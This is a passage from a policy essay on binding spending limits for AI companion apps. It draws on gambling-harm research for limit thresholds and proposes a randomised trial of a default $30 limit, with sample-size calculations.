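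Even a blocking budget would miss some purchases. According to Apple's *About alternative payment options on the App Store in the EU*, purchases through a developer's own payment system don't appear in the customer's App Store history, and Ask to Buy doesn't cover them. Microsoft's family controls have the same gap. In the United States, a 2021 court order requires Apple to let developers link to other ways to pay (Reuters, *Apple asks US Supreme Court to review contempt order*, 2026). Apple is fighting a contempt ruling over the fees it charged on some of those purchases, and the Supreme Court will hear arguments on 11 January 2027 (AppleInsider, *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit*, 2026). If app stores began to enforce spending limits, companion companies would have another reason to send customers to their websites.

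Banks have less reason to want higher spending, and some people who have been harmed by gambling value their help. *I need saving from myself* (Clifton, 2024) quotes a member of a research group run by the charity Money and Mental Health who had cut their daily cash withdrawal limit from £500 to £50. They believed that with the old limit "I would surely have relapsed many times by now". This is one person's account, but it shows that a bank limit can help without the bank knowing what the money is for. A companion user could do something similar by using one prepaid card for all companion apps and loading $30 onto it each month, though they would still have to avoid paying with other cards.

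A shared register could close the remaining gaps, but only if companies reported honestly. When the Bureau spoke to Campo, his site had nearly 400 users and made roughly $100 a month. A business that small might never connect to a register, and one that misleads users about privacy is a poor choice to handle the register's data. For larger companies, a register could store a code and an amount without names or conversations, which would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it. Nobody has yet measured the problem that a register would solve.

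For now, the most practical arrangement would require each companion company to offer a binding limit on everything it sells, because the company can count purchases made in its app and on its website. App stores would also offer their own binding budget for people who use several apps.

### How high the limit should be

In the example, the user chose $30. If the app gives every new user a starting limit, or a law sets a ceiling, someone else has to pick the number.

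Gambling researchers advise people to gamble no more than 1% of household income a month. In *Testing the acceptability and feasibility of the lower-risk gambling guidelines in Finland*, Palomäki, Latvala and colleagues (2024) explain how this limit was chosen. Researchers used 11 population surveys from eight countries to find a range of spending levels that best separated people who reported harm from people who didn't. They chose the final figure by looking at how quickly the risk rose across that range and by asking 10,000 people what they would accept, so the limit is partly a judgement about what people will put up with.

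For a household with an income of $3,000 a month, 1% is $30. But the guideline is for gambling, so a companion app couldn't use it as evidence that spending $30 is safe. The 778 Finns in the study generally found the guidelines clear and sensible, but those at risk of gambling problems were less positive, so the people who would benefit most from a low limit may be less willing than others to accept one.

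A spending limit can also allow for income by using a separate cut-off for each income group instead of a percentage. Langeland, Johnsen and colleagues (2022), in *One size does not fit all*, calculated cut-offs for four income groups from surveys of 14,630 Norwegian gamblers. They counted anyone who scored at least moderate risk on the Problem Gambling Severity Index as at risk.

| Yearly income before tax | Monthly cut-off | At-risk gamblers who spent more than the cut-off | People above the cut-off who were at risk |
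|---|---|---|---|
| Under NOK 200,000 | NOK 390 | 53% | 36% |
| NOK 200,000–399,999 | NOK 1,148 | 31% | 35% |
| From NOK 400,000 | NOK 2,202 | 31% | 68% |
| From NOK 500,000 or 600,000, depending on the survey | NOK 2,318 | 31% | 44% |

The cut-off for the lowest income group is about a sixth of the cut-off for the highest, so a single limit for everyone would be too loose for some or too tight for others. But in three of the four groups, more than two thirds of at-risk gamblers spent less than the cut-off. The surveys measured spending and harm at the same time, so they can't show that staying below these amounts prevents harm.

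The cut-off depended heavily on the statistical method. For all income groups together, the researchers found a cut-off of NOK 1,920 a month. Using the same answers, the method from most earlier studies gave NOK 354. Langeland and colleagues consider the older method unsuitable when few people have a problem. Even so, choosing a method partly means deciding how many people without a problem a limit may inconvenience.

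Account records give no firmer answer. *In search of lower risk gambling levels using behavioral data* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2022) compared the records of 35,753 Norsk Tipping customers with their answers to a self-test about harm. The best cut-off was a loss of about €54 a month, or €33 for customers aged 18 to 25. But spending distinguished harmed customers from others with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.58, little better than guessing. Between 11% and 18% of people below the cut-off reported harm, depending on the type of harm. Customers who had won more than about €55 a month also reported more harm than those closer to breaking even, which their losses in those months can't explain. Time spent gambling was a better guide, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67. Time may also be a better guide than spending for companion apps.

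No such study exists for companion AI, so the starting limit has to be based on prices and judgement. Thirty dollars would cover many ordinary subscriptions and perhaps a small extra, and a user who wanted more could have it a day and a half later. A starting limit based on income might fit people better, but users would have to tell the company what they earn. The company should not know how much they can afford to spend when it can already read what upsets them.

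A ceiling is harder to justify because users can't raise it. Langeland and colleagues describe two views on limits in gambling. In the "Reno model", companies and regulators inform gamblers and leave the choice to them, while supporters of the public health model accept compulsory limits for everyone. The objection that ceilings are paternalistic is stronger for companion apps, where the money buys a service. A low ceiling might deprive the young autistic man who considered his companion worth $40 of something he values, and he might understand its value better than a regulator does.

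Heavy spending is also an unreliable sign of a problem. *Gambling consumption and harm* describes a study in which 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending. Only 29% of that group were problem gamblers, so a limit aimed at heavy spenders would mostly restrict people without a gambling problem. The person quoted in Clifton's title ("I need saving from myself") had chosen to use the bank's tools. His experience supports offering people binding limits, but doesn't justify imposing the same limit on somebody who hasn't asked for help.

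There is still a reasonable case for a high ceiling that users can't change. Some people underestimate what they spend or don't notice that it is harming them, and a voluntary or adjustable limit will do little for them. A high ceiling could protect them from ruinous spending and leave almost everyone else unaffected. But regulators don't know how high to set it, because companies don't publish how spending varies between users. Estimates of total revenue also differ widely. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, estimated the revenue of the UK's AI companion sector at about £1.3 billion in 2024. That is more than ten times the $120 million that a news report forecast for companion apps in 2025, so the two figures must cover different things.

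Until companies publish better figures, a low starting limit that adults can raise seems better than a ceiling they can't. Paid random draws may be an exception that justifies a ceiling, because they closely resemble gambling. A ceiling is much easier to defend for children, and China's caps on children's spending in games are a precedent.

### A trial of the starting limit

The main doubt is whether a binding starting limit would make people better off, or only move their spending and frustrate them. A randomised trial could find out. Several companion apps would assign new customers who agreed to take part to one of three groups and follow them for six months:

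| Group | What the app does |
|---|---|
| No prompt | Leaves the limit tool in the settings |
| Prompted limit | Asks the user to set a limit, which they can decline |
| Binding default | Starts the user at $30 and delays any increase by 36 hours |

At the start, researchers would ask all participants how much they planned to spend on companion apps each month. Anyone whose average monthly spending went over that amount would count as having overspent. The question might make people more careful, as a survey seems to have done in an Australian gambling trial. All three groups would answer it, so the comparison would remain fair, but participants might overspend less than ordinary users.

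The spending figures must cover all companion apps, or the trial would miss spending that moved from one app to another. Participants would have to share their app store purchase histories as well as their card records. To measure regret, researchers could show participants their purchases a week later and ask which ones they would make again. They would also measure loneliness and general wellbeing each month, and distress on the day after the app refused a purchase.

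Suppose 10% of people in the group with no prompt overspend, and the binding default reduces this to 8%. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which is called 80% power. The two products in the second bracket measure how much chance variation to expect in each group. Three groups would need about 9,600 people in total, or about 12,000 recruits if a fifth dropped out.

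The number of people needed depends heavily on how common overspending is. If only 2% of users overspend and the default cuts this by the same proportion, to 1.6%, each group needs about 17,300 people. A small pilot should therefore measure the starting rate first.

The prompted group would mainly show how many people accept the invitation. If 5% of them set a limit and the limit halves their rate of overspending, the rate for the whole group falls only from 10% to 9.75%. Detecting that difference would take more than 220,000 people per group.

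If the default limit reduced spending in the original app but not across all apps, the limit would have to move to the app store. If total spending fell but people regretted just as many purchases, the default would mostly have blocked things they wanted, and voluntary limits would be the better policy. If regret fell but distress rose, the result would be harder to judge. Researchers could then find out how participants weigh the two by letting everyone choose, at the end of the six months, whether to keep the limit.
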